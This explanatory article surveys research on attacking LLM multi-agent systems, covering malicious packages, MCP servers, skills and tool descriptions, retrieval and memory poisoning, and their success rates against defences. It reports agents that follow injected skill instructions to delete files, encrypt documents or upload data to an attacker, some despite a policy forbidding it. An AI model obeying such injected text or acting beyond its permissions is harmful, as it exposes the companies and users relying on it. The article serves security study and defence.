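# Attacks on LLM multi-agent systems through software, data, memory and reasoning, and how they fare against defences

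## What is an LLM multi-agent system, and where does outside content enter it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using the result of each step in the next. It can use tools to search a mailbox, run code or change a file. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task and exchange messages or share state. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites uses in software engineering and scientific research, and growing adoption in finance and medical triage.

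An attacker can do more damage by tricking an agent than by tricking a standalone model, because an agent can send files or run commands itself. With a standalone model, the damage often ends with a bad answer, since a person still has to act on it.

### The parts of a system

A hypothetical office assistant, built from common components, serves a mid-sized company. Staff ask it to answer a supplier, find a contract or repair the script that produces the monthly report. It has an orchestrator, a mail-reading agent, a coding agent and a memory they all share.

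Each agent runs on a model that works only from its context, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. The mail-reading agent's context contains the developer's standing instructions, the current task, descriptions of the available tools and the text of any e-mails the agent has opened.

The model acts by calling tools. It writes out the name of a tool and its inputs, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result goes back into the context. The mail-reading agent can search, open and send mail. The coding agent can edit files, run commands and install packages, which are bundles of code published by other people.

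The orchestrator is the agent or program that assigns work to the other agents, called worker agents, and collects their results. If someone wants the figures from a supplier's e-mail in the monthly report, the orchestrator asks the mail-reading agent for the figures and hands them to the coding agent. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, call this arrangement hierarchical and distinguish it from pipelines, groups of peers and networks that change shape during a task. A hierarchy gives the company one place to enforce its policies, but whoever gains control of the orchestrator can influence every worker below it. Workers can also influence the orchestrator and each other. According to He and colleagues, most frameworks let agents act on messages from other agents without verifying them. The mail-reading agent's summary can therefore carry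 a sentence from a stranger's e-mail to the coding agent, even though the coding agent has no access to the mailbox.

Retrieval and long-term memory also supply text that nobody typed for the current task. Retrieval searches stored documents or memories and places the ones it selects in the context. The office assistant uses it to find the right contract among thousands of files. Long-term memory is text an agent saves in one session and can retrieve in a later one, such as a supplier's usual delivery day. Agents write these memories themselves, often from material that came from outside the company.

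Many tools come from third parties. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation (2026), the AI application first requests a list of tools from each server. The server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and input specification, and the application merges the lists from all connected servers into a single registry for the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the call to the right server and returns the result to the model. Text from the server's publisher thus enters the context both as a description before any call and as a result afterwards. A server can also change its descriptions and notify subscribed applications, which typically fetch the new list, so the model may later receive different text from what an administrator approved.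 The protocol covers only the exchange and leaves the application to decide how to manage what it receives.

A skill is a reusable set of written instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task. Agent Skills' *What are skills* describes an open format in which a skill is a folder containing a required instruction file and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference documents. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description, and it loads the rest when a task matches the description. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a skill that lets the company's model Claude fill in PDF forms. Unlike an e-mail, a skill is something an agent loads in order to follow it.

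### Entry points and the access they require

An attacker needs a way to put content into the system, and the available entry points depend on the attacker's access. An outsider can send or publish content that an agent later reads. An ordinary user can talk to the assistant but has no administrative rights. A component's publisher controls a package, tool, skill or model that the company installs. An insider with write access can edit the document store or the memory directly.

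| Entry point in the office assistant | When the content takes effect | Access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Request typed by staff | At once | Ordinary user |
| E-mail or attachment | When the mail-reading agent opens it | Outsider |
| Web page or public code repository | When the coding agent reads it | Outsider |
| Company document store | When retrieval selects the document | Insider, or an outsider whose file the company stores |
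| MCP tool description | When the application loads the tool list | Publisher |
| MCP tool result | After a call to the tool | Publisher, or an outsider whose text the tool passes on |
| Skill | At startup (description) or when a task matches (instructions and scripts) | Publisher |
| Package | When the coding agent installs or runs it | Publisher |
| The model itself | Whenever the model runs, or only on a trigger | Publisher |
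| Shared memory | When a later task retrieves the entry | Insider; a user or outsider must first get an agent to save it |

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. An attacker's knowledge can vary independently of their access. A black-box attacker sees only what any user sees, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the models' internal parameters, and a gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as which roles the agents have. An outsider who must know the exact retrieval software to succeed is a weaker threat than one who needs only an e-mail address. For this reason, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) records an attacker's position and knowledge as separate dimensions, along with the attacker's goal and whether the campaign lasts beyond one interaction.

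### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older software faced a related problem. Programs query databases in the language SQL, and for years attackers could type a fragment of SQL into a web form and have the database execute it. Developers can now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

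Language models do not separate instructions from data. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the most likely next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation distinguishes commands from material to work on. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV calling for approval, the model may act on that line instead of assessing the CV.

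Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, message or tool result. Developers can train models to prioritise genuine instructions, and can mark outside text as data. These measures make injection less likely, but David C argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks, and that injection may never be fully preventable. His argument is about whether injection can be ruled out, and experiments are needed to show how often a particular model will fail.

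System design often makes the problem worse. Developers usually intend the agent to give their own instructions the highest priority, followed by those of the company that runs the system, then the user's, and finally text from the environment. Chu finds that in most implementations, tool results and web pages enter the context without being marked as low priority, and the agent treats them as trustworthy.

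### Four layers of attack

Attacks on a multi-agent system fall into four layers, according to what the attacker must corrupt. An attack on the software supply chain corrupts something developers use to build the system: a package, tool, skill, model or update channel. An attack on data corrupts material the system takes in, such as an e-mail, a stored document or a model's training examples. An attack on memory corrupts text that an agent has saved for later sessions. An attack on reasoning corrupts the goal, the plan or the record of progress, for example by leading the orchestrator through substeps that each look valid but together do harm.

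Prompt injection is a mechanism that attackers can use against software, data, memory or reasoning, but some attacks do not need it. For example, malicious code in a package can run on installation without any model following injected instructions.

The layers overlap in practice. For example, a stranger might e-mail the company an instruction to copy all future invoices to an outside address. The office assistant's mail-reading agent saves this to the shared memory as though it were company policy. Three weeks later, when an employee asks for help with an invoice, the assistant retrieves the false policy and sends a copy to the outside address.

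The attack came in as data, but it belongs to the memory layer because, once the agent has saved the entry, deleting that entry stops the attack and deleting the e-mail does not. If the e-mail had asked for last month's invoices and the agent had sent them immediately, memory would have played no part and the attack would belong to the data layer. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of attacks on agents, uses a similar rule. It assigns each attack to one class according to its decisive mechanism, and counts an attack as memory or retrieval poisoning only if the attack could not work without the poisoned store.

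Such a rule still leaves room for judgement. Two coders independently classified the review's attacks and agreed on 79% of the 159 records available for comparison. In one disputed case, a backdoor (planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears) took effect while an agent was using a tool. One coder classified it as a tool attack and the other as a backdoor. The final classification was backdoor, because the tool was only where the damage appeared.

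### Insertion, activation and two success rates

In the invoice attack, insertion and activation are three weeks apart. Insertion is when malicious content enters some part of the system, here when the false policy is saved. Activation is when that content takes effect. If an agent reads a malicious web page and obeys it immediately, the two happen at almost the same time. Chu sorts attacks by the gap between insertion and activation: no gap, a gap within one session, a gap across sessions, or a gap unrelated to sessions. An example of the last is a backdoor in a model's parameters, which may stay inactive indefinitely until it is triggered.

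A long gap between inserting poisoned content and activating it makes an attack hard to detect. The insertion looks like an ordinary memory write, the activation looks like an ordinary memory read, and no single session contains both. This pattern is common in the literature. Of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues identified, 31 activate only when the system retrieves or recalls the poisoned content.

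The gap also means one attack can have several success rates. The injection success rate is the share of attempts in which the malicious content reaches the place the attacker needs it, which some studies take to be the store and others the context of a later task. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted, as the study defines it.

Suppose a tester sends the office assistant 100 malicious e-mails, each in a fresh trial. In 80 trials the mail-reading agent saves the false policy. In 40 of those 80, a later invoice task retrieves it, and in 10 of those 40 the assistant sends the invoice to the outside address. The injection success rate is 80% if it means stored and 40% if it means retrieved. The attack success rate over all attempts is

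0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10%.

A study that counted only the trials in which retrieval succeeded would report 25% for the same experiment. All four numbers are correct, but only the 10% is the chance that an e-mail from this attacker leads to a leaked invoice. Similarly, Chu cites an injection success rate of 98.2% for MINJA, an attack that plants memories through queries alone, but a company cannot tell from that rate alone how often an agent would go on to do harm.

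### What the literature covers

Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 sources, with a cutoff in July 2026, and kept 98, from which they extracted 284 distinct attacks. They counted attacks as distinct if they differed in mechanism, in the part of the system they exploit, or in how the attacker gets in and triggers the effect. Differences in wording or victim model alone did not count. The review does not use the four layers, so the last column below gives only the nearest match.

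| Class in the review | Distinct attacks | Sources | Nearest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 | 21 | Mostly supply chain |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 | Mostly data |
| Agent skills and supply-chain attacks | 51 | 17 | Supply chain |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | 21 | Memory or data |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | 24 | 10 | Depends on the carrier |
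| Backdoors and trigger-conditioned compromise | 19 | 14 | Supply chain or data |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 12 | Any |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | 4 | Reasoning |

(One source can describe attacks from several classes, so the middle column adds up to more than 98.)

These are counts of attacks described in papers, advisories and incident reports. They do not measure how often real systems have been attacked, and some of the attacks are only theoretical. The total also depends on how the coders separated one attack from another. Before reconciling their lists, the two coders had recorded 280 and 251 attacks, and only 164 of the 367 distinct records appeared on both lists. The review also found that most pairings of an attack with a proposed defence had never been tested. It is therefore better evidence of what researchers have studied than of which attacks pose the most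 danger.

Researchers have least studied attacks on planning (11 attacks from four sources) and attacks that depend on one agent compromising another (18 attacks). Baek and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or other materials, where most of the evidence came from single agents. Much of what is known about an assistant with an orchestrator and several workers is therefore inferred from tests on one agent at a time.

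## How can a package, tool or skill carry an attack into the system?

The office assistant runs largely on other people's software. Its coding agent installs packages, many of its tools come from MCP servers, and staff download skills for it from public marketplaces. A malicious component can do harm in two ways. Its code runs when someone installs the component or an agent calls it, while its written instructions take effect only when a model reads and acts on them.

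### Code and written instructions

Malicious code in a package or tool can run without any action by the model, and once it is running, a more cautious model does not help. Many package managers run a script supplied by the package during installation, so the code can act before anyone uses the package. An MCP server installed on the user's own machine also runs code when it starts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When MCP Servers Attack* that this code can do damage before the model or the user has interacted with the server. Most applications then start the server again at every launch without asking. The code has the permissions of the process that runs it, which on a developer's laptop may cover source code, saved passwords and access keys.

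An attack written as instructions works through the agent's own tools. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for making presentations. Its design advice includes an instruction to upload a backup of every edited file to a "central server", which belongs to the attacker. The agent uploads the files using network access the company gave it for other work.

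A scanner built for code will usually miss that line, because it looks for signs of known malicious software, such as dangerous function calls, blacklisted packages or download-and-run commands. A sentence about backups matches none of these. It could even be legitimate, if the company really does back up its files to that server. To recognise the attack, a scanner would need information about what the skill is for and where the company allows its files to go. In *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), one rule-based scanner flagged 46.9% of skills carrying malicious code but only 18.7% of skills carrying malicious instructions.

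Defences against prompt injection that mark outside text as data are also poorly suited to skills. Schmotz and colleagues argue that a skill consists entirely of instructions, so such a defence would have to separate bad instructions from good ones.

Attackers can also combine the two routes. In one class of skills that Guo and colleagues built, the written instructions have the agent prepare a file, which a script then loads to complete the attack. Neither part needs to look fully malicious when a reviewer reads it alone.

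### What each method requires

An attacker still has to get the component into the system or take control of one already there. The methods differ in how much the attacker and the victim each have to do.

| Method | What the attacker must control | What the user or agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | A publishing account and a name close to a trusted one | Pick the wrong component |
| Invented package name | A publishing account and a name that models tend to make up | Install the package without checking who published it |
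| Name collision | A tool or skill that shares a name with a trusted one | Make both available, or identify the component by name alone |
| Compromised maintainer | The maintainer's account or release process | Install or update the genuine component |
| Compromised dependency | Something the chosen component pulls in | Install or use the chosen component |
| Rug pull | A component the company has already approved | Keep using it and accept changes without a new review |
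| Malicious tool description | An MCP server or a shared tool library | Connect it and give the agent a task |

### Names that lead to the wrong component

Developers download packages from registries, which are public catalogues where almost anyone can publish. An attacker can register a name one letter away from a popular package and wait for someone to mistype it. In an agent system, the model can also choose the wrong name. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a genuine server called paypal-mcp-server and a malicious one called official-paypal-server. The model cannot check who runs either server, so it may treat the word "official" as evidence that the second is genuine and send the user's request to the attacker.

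Models writing code sometimes refer to plausible-sounding packages that do not exist. Normally the installation fails and someone fixes the code. However, an attacker can look for nonexistent names that models produce repeatedly and register a malicious package under one of them, without having to imitate a real package. The next time a coding agent invents that name, it installs the attacker's package.

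This attack depends on models inventing the same package name repeatedly, because a name invented only once is of little use to an attacker. Checking that a package exists protects an agent only until the attacker registers the name. After that, the agent also needs to check who published the package and how long it has been in the registry. Rates of invented names measured before 2025 come from models that vendors have since replaced, and they are a poor guide to agents that can search a registry before installing. Even a current rate would cover only the first step, because the attacker must also have registered the same name and the agent must install the package without review.

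Name collisions occur after installation. The tools from all MCP servers share one list, so a malicious server can offer a tool whose name and description closely resemble those of a trusted tool. If the model picks the malicious tool, the attacker receives whatever the agent passes to it. In the office assistant, a fake mail-sending tool would receive the text of outgoing e-mails.

Skills have the same weakness on a large scale. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million public skills collected in June 2026 and found that 58.73% shared a name with at least one other skill. Nearly all the shared names belonged to skills with different contents. Most of the collisions may well be accidental, but a skill that refers to another only by name still doesn't identify which one it needs, and an attacker can publish another skill with that name.

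### Trusted components that turn malicious

Checking a component's name does not help when the genuine component has been compromised. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account, or the automated system that publishes new versions, can release malicious code under the correct name, and users receive it when they install or update as normal. Supply-chain attacks have affected the JavaScript packages axios and Nx.

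An attacker can get the same result through a dependency, a component that another component needs. Package managers record dependencies in a standard file, but skills have no standard place for them. Jia and colleagues found that only 1.40% of skills had a field that could declare dependencies, although 36.60% depended directly on another skill, a package or an outside service. A reviewer must therefore piece the dependencies together from the skill's text, metadata and scripts.

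Jia and colleagues built a program to do this and then follow each dependency to the next. On 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 92% of the dependencies it reported were correct, and it found 98% of those present. One skill for designing websites in the style of Windows 95 named no packages, but the three other skills it named led to 1,754 packages. Rimraf, a small package that deletes files, was named directly by 1,495 skills and reached another 5,160 through skills they reused.

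The same program traced 3,413 skills to axios, 3,345 of them only through a dependency. These skills did not necessarily deliver malicious code. Many of the instructions name no version and install whichever is available at the time, so a user would have been exposed only by installing while a malicious version was available. The graph also includes optional dependencies that an agent may never load.

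The hidden share was much smaller for skills connected to a malicious label in public threat reports. Jia and colleagues found 194 such skills, of which 26 (13.4%) were connected only through a dependency. For suspicious patterns in general, such as commands that download and run a remote file, between 60% and 78% of the affected skills were connected only through a dependency, but these patterns justify a closer look and do not confirm an attack. The findings support checking dependencies, although the lowest figure is the one with the strongest evidence behind it.

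In a rug pull, a component is harmless when the company reviews it and becomes malicious later. The publisher may have planned this from the start, or an attacker may have acquired the component from an honest publisher. Zhao and colleagues explain that server configurations make this easy because they can include an option that fetches the newest version at every launch, so the code that runs may differ from the code an administrator reviewed. A remote MCP server runs on the publisher's own machines, so the publisher can change the code without the company installing an update. Zhao and colleagues don't give a separate success rate for rug pulls, and the rate would depend mostly on the victim's update settings. Fixing the version blocks automatic updates, but it doesn't prevent changes to a server that somebody else operates.

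Copying a skill into the company's own files protects it from silent changes, but the copy also remains if a marketplace removes the original for being malicious. Jia and colleagues found copies of a publicly reported malicious skill still in another collection, where any skill that depended on that collection could reach them. A copied skill can also contain an instruction to install the latest version of a package, so the software it installs can still change.

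### Malicious tool descriptions

A model chooses tools by their descriptions but cannot check those descriptions against the tools' code. An attacker can therefore put misleading claims or instructions in a description, an attack known as tool-description poisoning.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish several ways an attacker can use a tool's description. It can exaggerate what the tool does so that the model chooses it more often. It can request more information than the task needs, such as health records for a restaurant booking, on the pretext of avoiding allergies. It can also interfere with other tools. In one example, the attacker writes in a malicious tool's description that the agent must call it after every other tool, for a "security check", and pass it the other tool's output. The attacker then sees results from uncompromised tools.

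To find out which attacks work in practice, Zhao and colleagues built twelve malicious MCP servers, one for each part of a server that an attacker could corrupt. They installed the servers in Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor, and a host built with the open-source framework fast-agent. They tested ten combinations of these applications with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran each attack 15 times per combination, each time in a new conversation, and counted a run as successful if the attack achieved its aim without the application or the model stopping it.

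The table leaves out one of the twelve attacks, which targets the user's judgement. A resource here is data that a server offers to the application, and a prompt template is ready-made text that a user can insert into a request.

| Malicious part of the server | Average success | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Launch settings | 100% | 100% |
| Code in startup, tools, resources or prompt templates | 100% | 100% |
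| Tool results | 100% | 100% |
| Server name and description | 94% | 66.7–100% |
| Tool description | 89.3% | 0–100% |
| Resource contents | 67.8% | 0–100% |
| Resource description | 66.7% | 13.3–100% |
| Text from prompt templates | 61.1% | 0–100% |

(The last average comes from the paper's individual results. Its own summary row prints 46.7%, which those results do not support.)

The perfect scores for code are less impressive than they look because none of the applications checked whether a server did what it claimed to do, so nothing blocked the code once it was running. The trials don't show how well the same code would work in a restricted environment.

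How often a text attack succeeds depends heavily on the application as well as the model. With GPT-4o, the poisoned tool description worked in every attempt in fast-agent and in none in Cursor. When Zhao and colleagues gave fast-agent the standing instructions from Cursor, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. But the same attack succeeded in at least 93% of attempts with the other models they tried in Cursor.

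All the trials began with the malicious server already installed, so they do not measure how often a company would install one. The trials also used models from mid-2025, and the vendors have since released newer ones.

### A poisoned library shared by several agents

In a multi-agent system, one poisoned description can reach more than one agent. *FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) tested this on two experimental systems that plan a car's path. In both, agents choose tools such as object detection from a function library, a shared list of software functions with descriptions. The attacker can add functions to the library or change the descriptions, but cannot alter the models or their standing instructions.

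The first system, AgentDriver, has four agents. A perception agent calls functions to learn what is around the car, a memory agent adds past experience, a reasoning agent interprets the situation, and a planning agent chooses the path. The second, AgentThink, alternates between agents that reason and agents that call functions. Its designers built it around a single model, but Long and Li divided it into several agents for the experiment.

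The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker adds a malicious function whose description includes an example of a call to that same function, in the exact format that the agent has to produce.
2. The agent reads the list and tends to copy the example, so it calls the malicious function.
3. The function returns false information about the road, which the agent passes on as an ordinary observation.

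In AgentThink, every function-calling agent reads the same library, including the poisoned entry. In AgentDriver, only the perception agent uses the library. The other three agents never see the poisoned description, but it still affects them because they base their work on the perception agent's report and have no independent view of the road.

Step 2 mattered most, and the format of the description influenced the agent's choice far more than its meaning did. In AgentDriver, the agent called a function with an ordinary description 18.3% of the time. Adding a misleading statement raised this to 34.5%, and adding the imitation call raised it to 98%.

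Long and Li then compared the planned paths with those of human drivers in nuScenes, a set of recorded drives through Boston and Singapore. They counted an attack as successful if the planned path strayed more than a fixed distance from the human's within three seconds or led to a collision.

| Measure | AgentDriver, no attack | AgentDriver, attacked | AgentThink, no attack | AgentThink, attacked |
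|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Success" at 3 metres | 15.5% | 86.3% | 16.3% | 84.2% |
| "Success" at 6 metres | 2.5% | 82.3% | 2.4% | 79.5% |
| Average deviation | 1.46 m | 10.52 m | 1.57 m | 9.86 m |
| Collision rate | 0.25% | 4.58% | 0.31% | 3.57% |

The headline success rate of 86.3% should be compared with the rate when no attacker is present, which is 15.5% at a threshold of 3 metres because the system sometimes strays that far from the human path by itself. The 6-metre threshold separates attacks from ordinary error much better, and the attack still succeeds about 80% of the time. Most successful attacks caused a large departure from the human path but no collision.

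Passing the false report through more agents did not reliably correct it. When the report went through the memory and reasoning agents before reaching the planner, fewer paths went wrong at the strict thresholds. But at thresholds above 20 metres, 30% to 40% of paths still counted as successful attacks, while sending the report straight to the planner had lost most of its effect.

Long and Li also tried eight defences, which all added or rewrote text around the agents' instructions and inputs. The attack's success rate at 3 metres stayed between 78.7% and 86.3%. The best defence used extra instructions to restrict the model's behaviour. None checked who had added a function to the library or whether its output matched the sensors, so the experiment provides little evidence about a system that controls changes to its library. The experiment also assumes an attacker with write access. AgentDriver's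 agents use versions of GPT-3.5, which was already old when the paper appeared. A newer model might be less likely to copy an example from a description, but it would still have to detect false data returned by a function in its library.

For the office assistant, the equivalent would be a poisoned entry in the merged list of MCP tools. Every agent that loads the list would read the entry, which could also affect any agent that relies on those agents' summaries.

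### How often agents carry out a malicious skill

A malicious skill may fail because the agent never loads it, its script crashes, or the model ignores the crucial sentence. Guo and colleagues built a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners. To exclude skills that only looked dangerous, they ran each one before accepting it.

Guo and colleagues began with 108 combinations of attack route, type of harm and place of insertion. For each combination, a language model whose tendency to refuse had been removed wrote malicious skills disguised as real, harmless ones. They placed each skill in an isolated container with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and gave the agent a task that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring software recorded the files the agent opened, the programs it started and the network connections it made. A skill passed if this record contained a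 sign of the intended harm, or if a second language model judged with sufficient confidence that the harm had occurred. Skills that failed were revised up to three times.

Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two researchers then checked a sample of 300 and agreed with the label in every case. The pass rate was 94.5% for skills with malicious code, 91.9% for those that combined code and instructions, and 75.8% for those that used instructions alone.

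The 75.8% figure for instruction attacks includes cases in which the agent noticed the malicious text and refused. Guo and colleagues accepted these because the refusal showed that the skill was recognisably malicious. The share of attacks that agents obeyed could therefore be a good deal lower. The comparison between routes is still useful, because instruction attacks scored lower than code attacks even with this generous rule and several chances at revision.

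Hiding the instructions made them less reliable. When the whole skill served as cover for the malicious purpose, 89.7% passed. This fell to 74.3% when the attack sat in one to three sentences of an otherwise normal skill, and to 62.5% when it used hidden comments or invisible characters.

Schmotz and colleagues measured more directly whether agents obey malicious instructions. They inserted such instructions into 23 skills and paired them with realistic tasks, for 202 combinations. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, each in its default setup. Some instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting the whole file system or encrypting the user's documents and destroying the originals. Others, like the backup to a central server, could be acceptable or harmful depending on company policy.

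In single attempts, the rate at which models followed the plainly harmful instructions ranged from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Claude Opus 4.5 followed them in 15.9% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 62.2%. An attacker who can publish several versions of a skill is more likely to succeed. When Schmotz and colleagues tried each instruction at five places in the skill and counted any success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 66.7% of the instructions, compared with 46.3% in single attempts. The two tests used different sets of instructions and different judges, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Changing the user's task made no significant difference.

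Instructions whose legitimacy depended on company policy succeeded in 41% to 79% of cases when the agent had no policy to consult. It is hard to fault the agents for this, since a reasonable employee might also follow a backup instruction that nobody had forbidden. A more informative test added a policy that either prohibited or authorised the action to the agent's standing instructions. The averages below cover three models. The right-hand column gives the results when the attacker also added a sentence to the skill's short description, which the agent reads at startup.

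| Policy given to the agent | Instruction in the skill's main text | Description altered as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action prohibited | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Action authorised | 43.1% | 50.1% |

Agents performed a prohibited action about a quarter of the time. They performed an authorised action less than half the time, slightly less often than with no policy. The policy influenced these models, but they were poor at using it to tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. Adding one sentence to the description removed most of the prohibition's benefit.

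Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a script than when it was spelled out in the skill. Success rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for policy-dependent instructions and from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful ones. In many cases the agent ran the script without reading it first. The paper's text reports a larger effect for scripts than its tables show (an average increase of over 30 percentage points) and a smaller one for altered descriptions, so the direction of both effects is more certain than their size.

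Schmotz and colleagues did not tailor the instructions to a particular agent, and they expect a determined attacker who did so would succeed more often. Their results could also overstate the risk, because every trial assumed that the user had already installed the skill, and the vendors have since released newer models than the ones tested. The agents also worked alone. In the office assistant, the orchestrator might get the chance to refuse a prohibited upload, or the coding agent might have enough permissions to complete it before the orchestrator received any result.

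## How can poisoned documents or training data steer an agent?

An attacker can corrupt what the office assistant reads or what its model learned from, without changing its software. A poisoned document has no effect until the assistant retrieves it, whereas a poisoned training example changes the model before the company installs it. In both cases somebody else wrote the text, unlike memory entries, which agents write themselves.

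### How a document wins a place in the context

Retrieval usually relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A common way to compare a question's vector q with a document's vector d is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The dot product q · d multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

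The system then puts the k highest-scoring documents in the context, which is called top-k retrieval. For a collection D:

Top-k(q, D) = arg max Σ cos(q, d), summing over d in S, for all S ⊆ D with |S| = k

In words, of all possible sets of k documents, the system picks the set with the highest total score.

Suppose an employee asks which bank account to use for paying a supplier, and the assistant retrieves two documents. Let the question's vector be (3, 4), though real vectors contain hundreds of numbers.

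| Document | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's contract, with the correct account | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| General purchasing policy | (0, 5) | 0.80 |
| Poisoned text, with the attacker's account | (5, 0) | 0.60 |

The contract's score, for example, is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The poisoned text comes third, so it never reaches the model. The attacker then rewords it to resemble the question more closely, which moves its vector to (7, 24) and raises its score to 0.94. This puts it ahead of the purchasing policy, so it enters the context with the contract.

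Later the company stores an invoice that also gives the correct account. The invoice's vector is (5, 12) and its score is 0.97, so the poisoned text drops back to third place, although nobody has detected it.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers questions using documents retrieved from a collection. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attacker could make a RAG system give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. The attacker can add texts to the collection but cannot read it or query the model.

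A poisoned text works only if the system retrieves it for the target question and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that presents the false answer as fact. In a second version of the attack, the attacker also knows the retriever's parameters and uses them to raise the text's similarity score.

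They tested 100 questions from each of three datasets, adding five poisoned texts per question. The results below are for Natural Questions, which has a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia texts. The system retrieved five texts at a time, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers.

| What the attacker added | Share of retrieved texts that were poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
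| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts together | 96% | 97% |

The first row shows that retrieval achieves almost nothing by itself. In the last row, five poisoned texts among 2.68 million took nearly all of the five places in the context, so the model seldom had a correct text to compare with them. A larger collection did not help much, as the attack still succeeded 91% of the time on a dataset with 8.8 million texts.

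PoisonedRAG's texts contain only false statements and no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands hidden in documents won't detect them. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that most research on defending agents concentrates on injection and gives less attention to poisoning.

All these trials began with the poisoned texts already in the collection. How hard it is to plant them depends on the collection's source. Anyone can publish a web page or try to edit Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A company's own document store is harder to poison, because an outsider has to get the company to file a document and guess what employees will ask.

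### More correct text and newer models

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how adding texts that support the correct answers affects poisoning attacks. They ran 13 attacks on five question-answering datasets, then enlarged each collection twice with such texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers.

The table compares PoisonedRAG with a later attack, CorruptRAG. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG for an attacker who can add only one text per question, so this single text has to be persuasive by itself.

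| Attack on Natural Questions | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown to the attacker | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger version | 88% | 50% | 20% |

For most questions, the system retrieved only one correct text among the top five from the original collection. The added texts displaced poisoned ones, as the invoice did in the bank account example, and gave the model better evidence when a poisoned text was still retrieved. With the medium expansion, a score for how well the system retrieved PoisonedRAG's texts halved, from 0.96 to 0.48, while the attack's success fell by more than four fifths. Retrieving more texts brought in more poisoned ones but did not make most attacks more effective.

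How much this protects a company depends on how often its collection states the correct answer. A supplier's account number may appear in only one contract, whereas a well-known fact may appear hundreds of times. Zhang and colleagues also added correct texts for the questions under attack, but a company would not know in advance which questions an attacker would target.

Even on the original collection, PoisonedRAG's success rate was 62%, well below the 97% in the first paper. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the change of model, since Google had withdrawn PaLM 2. Their test also differed from Zou and colleagues' in other ways. It ranked texts by cosine similarity instead of the dot product, which does not divide by the vectors' lengths and so gives an attacker more room to inflate a score. It also used a language model to judge the answers instead of checking whether they contained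 the attacker's words.

The scoring method can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. With one poisoned passage per question, 60 answers from Llama-3-8B contained the attacker's answer, but some of these only mentioned the false claim or rejected it. A second model, used to check whether each answer endorsed the claim, classified 35 as endorsing it and nine more as uncertain. Even with no poisoned text in the collection, 17 answers happened to contain the attacker's words.

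With five poisoned passages per question, the count by matching words rose from 60 to 96. Once the model had a poisoned passage, that one passage was nearly always enough. When Dahal and Xiong kept only one poisoned passage at a time, at least one reproduced the attacker's answer in all 96 cases. They also tried passages designed to mislead only when combined with a genuine document, but these rarely worked. Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's answer for 27 of 311 such questions, and only seven of those answers depended on both texts.

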